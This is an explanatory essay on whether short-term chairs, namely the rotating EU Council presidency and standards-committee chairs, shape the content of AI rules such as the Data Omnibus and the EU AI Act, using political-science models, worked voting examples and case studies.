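# Short-term chairs and the content of AI rules

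## What a short-term chair controls

Governments, firms and experts negotiate many of the rules on artificial intelligence in bodies whose chairs serve short terms. In the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate their position on EU laws, the chair passes to another country every six months. Committees that write technical standards choose a chair for a few years at a time. In both settings, the chair runs the meetings and usually manages the draft under negotiation.

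In 2026 Cyprus and then Ireland chaired one such negotiation, over a bill to amend the EU's data protection rules, including those on using personal data to train AI. In June, the last month of Cyprus's term, the member states took a clause on AI out of the main text. Ireland took over on 1 July, and its draft put the clause back, as The Brussels Times reported in *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). On 21 October the member states agreed a common position that included the clause.

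The sequence is only suggestive. A text can change because a new chair wants it to, or because the governments have changed their positions and the new chair has noticed. Do short-term chairs change what a rule says on their own, or only when the others agree? If they do it on their own, the substance of AI law depends partly on which country happens to preside in which half-year, and people who want safety rules to last have to plan for that. To answer this, we have to start with what a chair controls.

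### The Council presidency

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament make EU laws together, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them. Each member state holds the Council presidency for six months, in an order that the Council fixes years ahead. With 27 members, a country's turn comes every 13.5 years, and Malta gets the same six months as Germany. In the Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner of 1952, each country held the chair for three months. The Treaty of Rome extended the term to six months, and it stayed at six after a 1975 report recommended twelve.

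To limit disruption when the presidency changes, three successive presidencies agree a common programme for 18 months, and each then writes a more detailed one for its own half-year. Poland, Denmark and Cyprus formed one trio, and Ireland, Lithuania and Greece form the next. The July 2026 handover from Cyprus to Ireland therefore also marked the change from one common programme to the next, so one would expect less continuity there than at handovers within a trio.

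The presidency chairs ministers' meetings on every subject except foreign affairs, and most of the meetings at the levels below. At the lowest level are the working parties, where national officials go through a bill article by article. Disputes they cannot settle go to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Ministers often do little more than confirm what the ambassadors have agreed. A speaker who described this structure to lobbyists in a talk for the Public Affairs Council (2026) advised them to identify the "Power Broker", meaning the chairs of the working party and of Coreper.

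The treaties contain very little of this. They fix the rotation and provide that the Council meets when its president convenes it. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019), a review of the research, traces the rest to the Council's rules of procedure and to habit. One of these habits is a duty of neutrality. According to the General Secretariat of the Council's *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), which the Council's permanent staff write for incoming chairs, the presidency may not favour its own preferences or those of any other member state, but it may bring its political priorities to the choice and handling of files. Ireland could therefore choose competitiveness as a theme of its term, and host an International AI Summit in Dublin in October 2026 under that heading, without breaching this duty.

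### One bill, step by step

Cyprus and Ireland chaired work on the Data Omnibus. The Commission published this bill in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package whose other main part, the AI Omnibus, amends the EU AI Act. Work on the Data Omnibus has so far involved most of the decisions a chair makes.

**Time.** Denmark held the presidency when the proposal arrived. A presidency decides how many working-party days a file gets and when ministers first see it, and it allocates meeting rooms and interpreters, which are scarce. Much of this happens early. Denmark drew up the *Draft agendas for Council meetings during the second semester of 2025* (2025) for the ministers' meetings of its whole term, and the Council circulated them the day before the term began. Any member state or the Commission can ask for an item on a ministers' agenda, but Häge points out that a file would struggle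 to get sustained attention at every level against the presidency's will. Other governments can check the presidency because it only proposes procedural decisions, which the Council takes by a simple majority of 14 states.

In the working party, delegations react to the Commission's proposal, and the presidency, as chair, turns their reactions into a compromise text, a redraft that it circulates to all of them. It repeats this as often as needed. Because the presidency keeps the single negotiating text, it chooses whose wording goes in and which objections can wait. Between meetings it can ask for written comments, and the Council of the EU's rules of procedure require delegations that want an amendment to supply specific wording. It also meets governments one at a time in what Brussels calls confessionals, where they tell the chair how far they could really go. No other delegation has that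 information. Permanent staff help the chair with the wording and, to varying degrees, with the content. Working parties never vote, so the chair judges when a point is settled.

**Numbers.** When the chair thinks that enough governments can live with the text, it seeks a negotiating mandate, the position that the Council will defend in talks with the Parliament. Enough means a qualified majority, which the Council uses for about 80% of EU legislation. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of member states, in practice 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a text, because only 14 remain. A smaller group can block it if it represents more than 35% of the population and has at least four members, so three big countries cannot hold up the other 24. An abstention counts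 as a vote against.

On 21 October 2026, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position on the Data Omnibus, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Although Germany is the most populous country in the EU, the three could not block the position because a blocking minority needs at least four states. The chair still had a choice to make, because governments in the Council prefer consensus and often keep bargaining after there are enough votes. The presidency decides whether to make another concession or move to a decision, which partly depends on working out which governments' votes it can do without.

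**Trade-offs.** The next stage is the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text. According to Häge, nearly all agreements on EU laws from 2014 to 2016 were reached this way. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's version and one for the compromise. The presidency speaks for the Council, so it has a large say in what to give up, what to get in exchange, and when to ask the ambassadors for more room to negotiate. It cannot depart from the mandate on its own. For the Data Omnibus, this stage has not begun. The Parliament expects to fix its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. By then Lithuania will be in the chair, the fourth presidency to handle the bill, and will defend a mandate that the governments agreed under Ireland's presidency.

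Parliament and the Council must both approve a trilogue deal, and the presidency opens the Council's final vote. Another member state or the Commission can ask for a vote, but a majority of members must support the request, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* The AI Omnibus has already passed this stage. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) appeared on 29 June, two days before Cyprus handed over the presidency. Presidencies like to finish files before they leave, and that deadline puts pressure on everyone, including the chair.

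### Chairs of standards committees

Unlike the Council, which is chaired by a government, a standards committee is chaired by an individual, who usually has an employer. Engineers whose companies will later have to build to the standard do much of the work. The rules require the chair to be neutral, but the chair's salary comes from a firm or public body with a stake in the result.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile telephony, has unusually explicit rules about its chairs. Under the *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2025), the members of each technical group, most of them companies, elect a chair from among their own representatives for two years. The chair can stand for a second term, but for a third only if nobody else has stood by the deadline, about two weeks before the election. Candidates need a letter of support from the member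 they represent. A chair who moves to another company in mid-term needs a new letter and keeps the post only if the group agrees by consensus; otherwise the group holds a special election. The chair must act impartially and in the interests of 3GPP, and if 30% of the members ask for it, the group holds a secret ballot on dismissal. The chair of the body that co-ordinates the whole partnership serves for one year, normally without renewal.

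3GPP groups aim for consensus. If they cannot reach it, the chair can call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. To choose between options A and B, the group votes on one and then, only if it fails, on the other. The chair chooses the order. The order usually does not matter, because at most one option can reach 71%. But if 71% would accept A and 71% would accept B, which requires at least 42% to accept both, the option the chair puts first wins and the group never votes on the other.

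Terms are longer at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Under the directives ISO shares with the IEC, its electrical counterpart, the national body that runs a committee's secretariat nominates the chair, who can serve for up to six years, or nine with extensions. The convenor of a working group, where most of the drafting happens, serves terms of up to three years, with no limit on renewals. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the standards for the EU AI Act, also give their committee chairs renewable terms of several years. A Council presidency is much shorter than any of these terms. A 3GPP chair who serves two full terms holds the post eight times as long as Ireland will hold the presidency.

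### Scheduling power and proposal power

Häge sorts the chair's decisions into two powers, and the distinction is worth keeping because the evidence on each is quite different.

Scheduling power is control over which files the body discusses, when, and for how long. It rests partly on formal rules, and a presidency uses it to advance its priorities by spending meeting time on them. Finland, for example, used its 1999 presidency to promote the "Northern Dimension", an EU policy towards the union's northern neighbours. It put the subject in its work programme and on the agendas of several Council formations, and held a ministerial conference on it. This gave the idea a permanent footing, which years of earlier lobbying had not done.

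Proposal power is control over the text under negotiation and over when the chair puts it to a decision. It rests on an informal understanding that somebody has to draft compromises, and a chair can use it to pull the result towards its own preferences. France did so in 2000, when it chaired the negotiations on the Treaty of Nice. According to the account Häge summarises, its "compromise proposals" were in effect the French position, and it used its control of the text and the process to exclude alternatives.

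Other governments tolerate a chair that favours its own subjects much more than one that slants a compromise. They openly accept the first because rotation evens out the advantage, and because the worst a hostile chair can do to a file is usually to delay it by six months. A slanted compromise harms them directly, and they can respond with amendments of their own. In practice, though, control over timing can also affect content. A chair who delays a vote until a reluctant government changes its mind may get a different law.

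### The EU AI Act

Most of these negotiations centre on the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, for example in hiring, credit scoring and policing, if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes it mainly requires disclosure, and it places no requirements on most other uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

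The Act states many of these duties in general terms and leaves the details to others. For high-risk systems, the details come from harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC draft at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. For general-purpose models, independent experts chaired the drafting of a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. The Act itself has meanwhile gone back through the Council, and the later deadlines in the AI Omnibus have applied since July 2026.

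## The case that a brief chairmanship changes what rules say

Governments guard their say over EU law, yet every six months they hand the chair's powers to one of their number. People who think chairs change what rules say usually begin by asking why governments accept this, since the answer also explains where a chair's influence would come from. Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist, has taken this argument furthest. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, complained that the usual models of negotiation have no place for a chair, because they treat the parties as equals who differ only in what they want, what they know and what they could do without a deal.

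### What the chair knows and controls

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why states give a chair the job of managing the agenda, brokering agreements and representing the group. Without a chair, each government hides how far it would really go, because revealing its limit invites the others to push it there. Governments also exaggerate their own concessions and play down everybody else's, so talks can collapse even though some text would have suited them all. Agendas fill up, or keep shifting as coalitions change. A group of states also needs somebody to speak for it when it bargains with outsiders.

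The chair has two advantages over everyone else, control of procedure and better information. Governments confide in it privately, and it knows better than anyone how much of an outcome is its own doing. Knowing this matters most when the chair bargains with outsiders, as the Council presidency does in trilogues, because the other governments cannot easily tell whether their negotiator made a concession willingly or was forced into it.

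Tallberg assumes that a chair will use these advantages for itself as well as for the group. He describes the effect in two steps, which he admits is a simplification. The chair first helps the parties reach an agreement that captures all the available joint gains. Several agreements usually do this, and the chair steers the parties to the one closest to its own preferred outcome.

This claim is more modest than it may sound, and it is hard to check. In any single deal, a self-interested chair and an honest broker look much the same, because in both cases the governments that vote for the text prefer it to no deal. The difference would show only if the texts leaned towards the chair's side over many deals, so researchers have turned to statistics.

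Tallberg expects the lean to depend on how the chair gets the post. Members who elect a chair can choose somebody with moderate or weak views on the subject and watch that person closely. Where the post rotates, every government gets a turn, so they have less reason to police each other. They also know the term will soon end, which Tallberg counts as a control in itself. Its strength depends on what the other governments can gain by waiting.

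### The power of a single offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) gave an older and more exact version of Tallberg's second step in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which models local referendums on public spending in the United States. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Earlier theory held that majority voting would produce the budget preferred by the median voter, the one in the middle. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that this only works if somebody is free to propose that budget. An official who is the only one able to make proposals can ask for more, up to the point where a majority would prefer the fallback.

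The official therefore gains most when the fallback is worst. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the worse the bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they approve a project that every one of them thinks too expensive. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because they then no longer face the threat of no service at all. The officials they had in mind were people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more of what they provide.

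Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test in Oregon, where a formula based on a school district's 1916 figures capped what it could raise without a vote. Districts with a low 1916 base faced a harsh fallback, so the model predicts that they would spend more than otherwise similar districts. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing that study.

Laboratory experiments do show that the fallback matters. *Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) describes work on the airline committees that allocated landing slots at four busy US airports. These committees had to reach agreement, and had done so every six months for a decade, though nobody was sure what the regulator would do if they failed. When Plott and his colleagues ran experimental committees, keeping members' preferences the same and changing only the consequence of failure, the results changed.

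### Seven members and one chair

A small example shows how much a chair could gain in this way. Seven members are negotiating how strict a rule should be, on a scale where 0 means no rule. Their ideal points are 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90, and each member judges a text only by its distance from their own ideal point. A text needs five of the seven votes to pass (71.4%, which meets the 71% that 3GPP requires). The chair is one of the seven, has one vote, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A member who is indifferent votes yes.

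Suppose the reversion point, meaning what applies if the offer fails, is 0. The member at 40 will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 40 as 0 is. In general, a member with ideal point x accepts a stricter text y over a reversion point r as long as y is no greater than 2x − r. With r at 0, the seven members' limits are 20, 50, 80, 100, 120, 150 and 180.

A chair at 90 needs four votes besides its own, and the easiest to win are those of the members at 75, 60, 50 and 40. The member at 40 has the lowest limit of the four, 80, so the chair proposes 80 and it passes. A chair at 10 proposes 10, which passes unanimously because everyone prefers it to no rule. With the same members and voting rule, the result is 80 under one chair and 10 under the other.

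Five members, those from 10 to 60, would rather have 50 than 80. They have enough votes to pass a rule at 50, but nobody can offer it.

Now suppose that a rule at 30 is already in force and stays if the offer fails. The member at 40 is 10 points from that rule and will accept nothing above 50, so the chair at 90 gets 50. The chair at 10 wants to weaken the rule, but only the members at 10 and 25 want anything below 30, so it stays at 30.

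| Reversion point | Result with a chair at 10 | Result with a chair at 50 | Result with a chair at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No chair can move a rule that already stands between 40 and 60. The chair would need five members who want it stricter or five who want it weaker, and there are at most four of each. Political scientists call the set of texts that no winning group would replace the core. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, found the core a fairly accurate guide to what people chose in experiments on committees that voted by simple majority and under a closed rule, which bars amendments.

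On this account, the chair has the most influence where there is no rule yet, or where the existing rule is far from what most members want. A first law on a new technology fits that description better than an amending bill does. If the Data Omnibus fails, for instance, the current data protection rules stay in force, so a government that likes them loses little by refusing a poor offer.

The chair's influence also depends on the voting threshold. If all seven members had to agree, the member at 10 would set the limit, and with a reversion point of 0 the chair at 90 would obtain only 20. If four votes were enough, the same chair would obtain its ideal point of 90. This illustrates Tallberg's point that majority voting gives a chair more room to shape the outcome than unanimity does. It also means that the presidency loses some of that room when the Council keeps bargaining after it has the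 necessary votes, as it habitually does.

### Waiting for the next chair

The argument so far depends on the chair's offer being final, but a short-term chair's offer usually isn't, because members who dislike it can wait for the next chair.

Suppose again that the reversion point is 0 and today's chair prefers 90, but everybody expects the next chair to propose 40 and nobody loses anything by waiting. Six members prefer 40 to no rule, so 40 would pass. Members therefore compare today's offer with 40 instead of 0. Only four want anything stricter than 40, which is one vote too few, so today's chair can get 40 at most.

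But if the negotiation must end under today's chair, because the money runs out or an old law expires, the alternative to the offer is again 0 and the chair again obtains 80. Most cases fall in between. If there is an even chance that the negotiation will last until the next chair takes over, the member at 40 has an even chance of getting its ideal rule and an even chance of getting no rule. The member values those odds the same as a text 20 points from its ideal, so today's chair can obtain 60.

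The deadline also makes the chair's threat believable. If members vote down 80 with months to go, they can expect a better offer, because they know that the chair at 90 would still much prefer 60 to nothing. When no time is left for another offer, voting down 80 leaves them with nothing.

A deadline of this kind has to bind the members whose votes the chair needs. The last day of a presidency does not bind them by itself, because the file passes to the next country without lapsing. It puts the most pressure on the chair, which helps the other members.

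Waiting also protects members only as far as they can expect something better from the next chair. Suppose the successor is at 10 and has a deadline in its term, so it will obtain 10. The member at 40 would then rather accept anything up to 70 than wait, and today's chair at 90 loses just 10 points. A moderate successor therefore constrains today's chair much more than an extreme one on the opposite side.

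*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) gives economists and political scientists a standard model of a changing proposer. Legislators divide a fixed benefit. One of them, picked at random, proposes a division, and if a majority doesn't approve it, a proposer is picked at random again. With seven legislators, each can expect a seventh of the total on average if the proposal fails. The proposer therefore needs to give three others only a seventh each, or less if they are impatient, and keeps the rest. That leaves the proposer with four sevenths (57%) if the legislators are fully patient, 79% if delay halves the value of the benefit, and all of it if there is no second round. The proposer gets less when the others are more patient, but still gets four times an equal share when they are fully patient.

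The same device works on the seven-member scale. The setup assumes that each new chair is chosen at random from the seven, that waiting carries no penalty, and that the members end up with 0 if the last chair fails.

| Chairs still to come before the deadline | Result with a chair at 10 | Result with a chair at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 |
| One | 39 | 61 |
| Two | 49 | 51 |

The middle row comes from what members expect of the last chair. Depending on who that is, the result will be 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75 or 80. These results are on average about 21 points away from the member at 40, so it will accept anything up to about 61 now. The member at 60 sets the lower limit in the same way. In the bottom row, members compare the offer with outcomes that have already moved towards the middle, so the chair has almost no influence left.

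So a short term weakens a chair unless a deadline falls near it. In the Council, the order of presidencies is known years ahead, so governments can guess which country will preside in the decisive half-year. They have a reason to hurry if that country's position is far from their own, and to delay if it is close.

### When the assumptions fail

The example rests on several simplifications, and some of them favour the chair.

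The assumption that nobody can amend the chair's text fits the Council worst. Warntjen (2007), in *Through the Needle's Eye*, a doctoral thesis on the Council presidency, argued that Tallberg credits the presidency with a monopoly over proposals that it does not have. Other governments can propose their own wording, so the presidency only moves first. If any five members in the example can amend the chair's text before the final vote, a chair at 90 does best to propose 60, because five members would lower a text at 80 but only four would lower one at 60. A chair at 10 proposes 40. The gap between the two chairs' outcomes shrinks from 70 points to 20. If four members are enough to amend, the result is 50 under any chair.

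But amending takes work. The members who would prefer 50 have to find each other, agree on wording and hold together, and unlike the chair, they don't know each other's limits. Laboratory evidence also suggests that moving first is still an advantage when members can amend. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had subjects play a version of the Baron and Ferejohn game with and without amendments. Amendments led to more delay and a more equal division, but the proposer got more than its coalition partners in both versions.

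Real bills have many dimensions. Members who agree on how strict a rule should be may disagree about which firms it covers, so coalitions can form and re-form. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a series of simple majority votes can generally lead from almost any text to almost any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much weaker assumptions about what voters want. Someone who controls the order of the votes can use this to reach a result that every voter likes less than the starting point.

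Three voters are enough to show this. In each text below, the first number is how strict the rule is and the second is how many firms it covers. Voter A's ideal is (30, 20), B's is (70, 20) and C's is (50, 56). Each voter prefers the text nearer to their own ideal. Each new text goes up against the one above it, and two votes win.

| Text | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who votes for it |
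|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 32) | 23 | 23 | 24 | starting point |
| (50, 10) | 22 | 22 | 46 | A and B |
| (12, 31) | 21 | 59 | 45 | A and C |
| (90, 74) | 81 | 58 | 44 | B and C |

The three voters start from a compromise. After three honest majority votes, they end with a text that all of them think is far worse. At each step two of them gain a little and the third loses a lot.

Not every chair can obtain any text they want. The group could vote again and return to the compromise, so the chair must also be able to stop the voting. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, showed that moving a group towards the centre of its members' positions is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. High voting thresholds also limit the chair. If five of seven members must agree, any three winning groups share at least one member, which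 guarantees that at least one text is safe from replacement when the texts vary along two dimensions, but not when they vary along three.

Voters can also look ahead. If A and B see where the first vote leads, they will vote against it. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reviews a literature in which a chair has almost dictatorial power over voters who back the option they prefer at each stage, but much less over voters who think ahead. The article adds that this literature considers only one type of agenda. Under other types that ordinary parliamentary practice allows, the chair keeps more influence over voters who think ahead.

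The best-known experiment on whether real people look ahead began with a flying club. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how the club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at one meeting. A few hundred possible fleets were still under consideration, and members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine were members themselves and had a chance to shape the agenda. According to Plott's later account, the agenda was designed, without the other members' knowledge, to produce the fleet that one member liked best, and the club chose that fleet.

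A single meeting proves little, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran a laboratory experiment using the preferences that members reported in a questionnaire after the meeting, altered, if anything, to be less favourable to the agenda. They gave subjects these preferences by paying them according to which option the group chose, and labelled the options with letters so that views on aircraft wouldn't affect the choices. When they changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the groups' choices changed.

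Plott cautioned that the laboratory results apply to the club itself only if its members' real preferences were close to those in the laboratory and the members voted on them in the same way as the subjects did. I would add that the Council's diplomats, unlike the members of a flying club, negotiate with each other every week, so a chair who tried the trick would have to face them again.

A chair who knows everyone's preferences can propose the most the decisive member will accept, but a chair who is unsure has to leave a margin. If the chair is at 90 and thinks the decisive member is equally likely to be at 40 or 35, an offer of 80 fails half the time and leaves no rule. An offer of 70 passes in either case, so the chair offers 70 and gives up 10 points if the member is at 40. Private talks with each government are worth roughly that much to the presidency. Governments also misstate their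 positions in those talks because a member at 40 who is taken for a member at 35 gets a text 10 points closer to its own position.

**The members meet only once.** Governments in the Council negotiate with each other over hundreds of files, and each will hold the chair in turn. Tallberg concludes that they will give the current chair some latitude in return for the same latitude later. Warntjen doubts that such a bargain can hold when a government has to wait so many years for its turn. He thinks governments gave the presidency only enough power to co-ordinate the talks, and kept the right to propose texts of their own.

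## The case that chairs mostly broker other people's deals

People who work in and around the Council tend to describe a much weaker chair than the one in the seven-member example. Warntjen interviewed 32 of them in Brussels in June 2005, and most said the presidency had only a limited effect on legislation. Jean-Louis Dewost, a French lawyer in the EU institutions, called the office *une responsabilité sans pouvoir*, responsibility without power. Coman, Costa and Sierens (2024), in *The Council Presidency in EU Studies*, describe this as the dominant view in the years before the 2004 enlargement and quote Commission insiders who called the presidency "a chairman, not a president". Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, attacked this view but agreed that it was the conventional wisdom.

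On this view, the chair does a lot of work and takes the blame if the talks fail, but the law's content comes from other people.

### What holds a chair back

A presidency cannot start a law. The Commission writes the first draft, so it has chosen the subject, the definitions and most of the articles before a working party meets. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, puts this first among the reasons for doubting that the chair sets the agenda. But the Commission does pay attention to who will be in the chair. One of its officials told Warntjen that it had begun preparing with Finland a year before the Finnish presidency of 1999. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*, cites research showing that the Commission tends to bring out proposals when the presidency's priorities are close to its own. A country's turn in the chair can therefore affect which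 drafts arrive, but the Commission decides what they contain.

Most files are also already under way when a presidency takes them over. A national diplomat told Warntjen that presidencies inherit 80% of their legislative agenda, and a Council official said 90%. Officials also gave 90% to Schout and van Schaik, in *Reforming the EU Presidency?* Vaznonytė measured the agendas of presidencies since 2009 and found that they differ by about 30% in the attention they give to each policy issue, and that the rest carries over. But a chair redrafts the files it inherits, so an inherited agenda limits its choice of subjects much more than its choice of words. Ireland, for example, inherited the Data Omnibus from Cyprus, and its draft restored the AI clause. The stage a bill has reached probably matters more. A deputy ambassador told Warntjen that a presidency had some freedom during the first reading,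 the first round of the legislative procedure, but that afterwards it was "almost impossible" to leave a mark.

The rotating presidency has also lost influence since 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the European Council, the summit of heads of state and government, its own president. Lucas Schramm and Wolfgang Wessels, whose work Coman summarises, now describe the rotating presidency as an agent of those leaders.

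The Council's handbook has barred presidencies from favouring their own preferences, in almost the same words, since at least 1996, according to Häge. Governments commonly follow this rule by sending one person to run the meeting and another to speak for the national position. The chair also has practical reasons to stay neutral. Other governments will tell it their real limits only if they trust it not to exploit them, and within months it will be an ordinary member again, sitting under chairs it may have annoyed. Tallberg thought that rotation would make governments indulge each other. The sceptics think it makes them careful, which seems more likely because offended colleagues can retaliate the following week.

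The rule is vaguer than it looks, however. In the same handbook, the General Secretariat of the Council tells chairs that they must act when talks stall, and that suggesting compromises "inevitably means that political choices have to be made". People can agree that a chair should be neutral and still disagree about whether it was, as they did over Ireland's handling of the Data Omnibus in 2026.

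The Council's preference for consensus also restrains the chair, though it is hard to know how strong it is. Warntjen (2008) points out in *The Council Presidency* that recorded votes cover only a fraction of the Council's decisions. The first reading has no time limit, so a bill without enough support can wait until governments change. A bill that eventually passes without opposition may still have gone through hard bargaining.

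The chair also relies on the Council's permanent staff, who keep the record of what governments have discussed and decided. They brief each new team, advise it on procedure and go with it to trilogues. The Council's lawyers give opinions that the presidency does not control. A chair who wants to reopen an old compromise faces officials who remember why it was made that way. Relying on the staff probably restrains small countries more than large ones, which bring more expertise of their own. But the staff also strengthen the chair, because they collect information on every government's position and pass it to the presidency.

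Some scholars go further and argue that a country loses influence by taking the chair. As Warntjen explains their reasoning, a government in the chair attracts attention and wants to look fair and productive. Observers judge it by the deals it closes, and if its own demand is one of the obstacles, that is the demand it can most easily drop. Allerkamp (2015), in *The Presidency Effect*, describes governments shifting their positions before and during their presidencies, and cites research showing that a government in the chair is less likely than others to vote against a text or abstain. The voting figures are weak evidence of lost influence, because the chair affects when a text comes to a decision and can hold back one it would oppose. A chair would also vote for a text whether it had shaped the text to its own liking or given way. Warntjen's own statistics suggested that countries gain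 from holding the chair in the final stages of a bill.

### Why governments hand a rival the chair

If the chair has real power, it is odd that governments give the office to whichever country is next on the list, even one whose aims they oppose. Tallberg's answer to this delegation puzzle was that talks without a chair break down in predictable ways, so governments accept the risk. Häge also presents an answer from the political scientist Mareike Kleine, which fits the sceptics' view better.

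In Kleine's account, an EU law sometimes causes a government so much trouble at home that it might refuse to apply it. The other governments would rather give way on a point than watch the law fail, so they have an understanding that they will accommodate a government in serious difficulty even when they could outvote it. This gives every government a reason to claim to be in difficulty, so the presidency has to judge which claims are genuine. It hears each government in private, writes a compromise that grants what it thinks reasonable, and decides whether to push for a vote.

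The other members accept the chair's judgement only if the chair has nothing to gain from the concession. Kleine therefore expects a chair that wants the concession for itself to leave the file alone until its term is over. If she is right, the chair has real authority except on the files where it would be most tempted to abuse it.

Häge thinks the two answers complement each other. He also explains why the other governments more readily tolerate a chair using its scheduling power than its proposal power. When a presidency schedules extra meetings for a favourite file, the others benefit too, because the chair works harder on files it cares about and finishes more of them. If it stalls a file, the others may even prefer the delay to six months of bargaining under somebody they distrust, and forcing the file back onto the agenda would be more trouble than it was worth.

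A slanted compromise has no such side benefit, so the other governments have reason to fight it. They can also stop co-operating with a chair that goes too far, because most of the chair's powers rest on custom. This helps to explain why governments risk letting a rival hold the office.

If Häge is right, chairs should have a clear effect on what the Council discusses and a weak one on what its laws contain. He admits that some of the evidence doesn't fit. Researchers have found that countries in the chair during budget negotiations get more money, even though a budget shows everybody exactly who gets what. He writes that it is still a puzzle why the other countries allow this.

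### Chairs that gave way

Most of the case studies that Häge reviews support the sceptics. When Germany held the presidency in 2007, its government favoured an accommodating line towards Russia. According to Verhoeff and Niemann, it dropped that line to build a common position that more critical governments in eastern Europe could also support. Ireland chaired the negotiations that produced the EU's Constitutional Treaty in 2004, and Dür and Mateo argue that it could mediate effectively only because it stayed neutral on the most controversial questions.

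Every government had a veto in both negotiations, so even a self-interested chair would have had little room to pursue its own aims. Ordinary laws, including the EU AI Act, need only a qualified majority, and the evidence on those is less clear. Portugal and then Britain chaired the Council in 1992, and both were in the minority on a directive limiting working hours. Neither could use the chair to win over the other governments. Britain, which had serious reservations, stalled the directive instead of trying to rewrite it, much as Kleine would predict. The Council adopted it the following year.

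Germany was bolder during one of its presidencies in the 1990s. While the Council was negotiating a directive on industrial pollution, the German chair proposed a last-minute change that would have brought the text closer to German rules. The other governments resisted fiercely, but parts of the proposal still got into the directive. Wurzel, who studied the case, called this the exception that proves the rule, but it is an awkward exception because the chair openly broke the norm and still got part of what it wanted.

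The interviews also contain evidence for both views. An ambassador from one of the smaller countries told Warntjen that the presidency was "only running the show", and that drafting the final text could force the chair to compromise its own national position. But the same ambassador described considerable influence, saying that proposals usually have no impact unless the presidency takes them up, and that a presidency is the "only period, when you know what's going on". The officials who told Schout and van Schaik that the agenda was 90% fixed also described chairs who could tilt results, for example towards deregulation. Diplomats who have chaired, or soon will, have an obvious reason to say that chairs don't abuse the position.

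### How a neutral broker can still tilt a text

Those who find influence can accept most of these case studies. A norm against slanted texts works only against slants that somebody notices and thinks worth fighting. Suppose that fighting a clause, which means finding allies, drafting an alternative and annoying the chair, is as bad for a government as losing five points on the seven-member scale. It will then let a slant of four points pass. Case studies of fights will miss that slant, but four points on each of thirty files is a large gain for the country holding the presidency. Häge leaves open whether the gains are too small for the others to bother with or whether the chair manages to conceal them.

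A chair can conceal things because it alone knows what it learned in private talks. The others can still judge it by its known views, and Häge expects them to believe a moderate chair more readily than an extreme one. A moderate chair may therefore get more of what it wants.

Vaznonytė broadly sides with the sceptics and writes that the presidency "does not dictate its specific policy preferences", but she makes an exception for trilogues, because the chair can present the result as the best deal that the Parliament would accept. Trilogues settle most EU laws, so her exception applies to most legislation.

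The other reply is Tallberg's point that a broker picks one of several acceptable compromises. In the seven-member example, the group would accept either 40 or 60, so a chair could propose either and sincerely call it neutral. To rule out influence, the sceptics would have to show that chairs choose the same text whatever their own views, or that the acceptable range is usually too narrow to matter.

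### What is in dispute

Both sides agree that presidencies push their favourite subjects, that they know more than other governments do, and that they cannot pass a text without enough votes. They disagree about these points:

- **Whether delay is harmless.** The sceptics treat a stalled file as six months lost, but the majority may change in the meantime.
- **Whether laws lean towards the chair, and why.** Most statistical studies find that they do. Häge warns that the same pattern would appear without any influence if chairs shelved the files on which they were in the minority and finished the rest.
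- **How long the chair's better information lasts.** Governments learn each other's positions as talks go on, and the Commission attends trilogues and can contradict a misleading account of them. Warntjen's interviewees thought that the chair's advantage shrinks but survives, even on contentious files.
- **What neutrality does to a chair's behaviour.** If the norm itself restrains chairs, they should soften their position on every file. If Kleine is right, they should broker where they already agree with the majority and drop the files where they don't.
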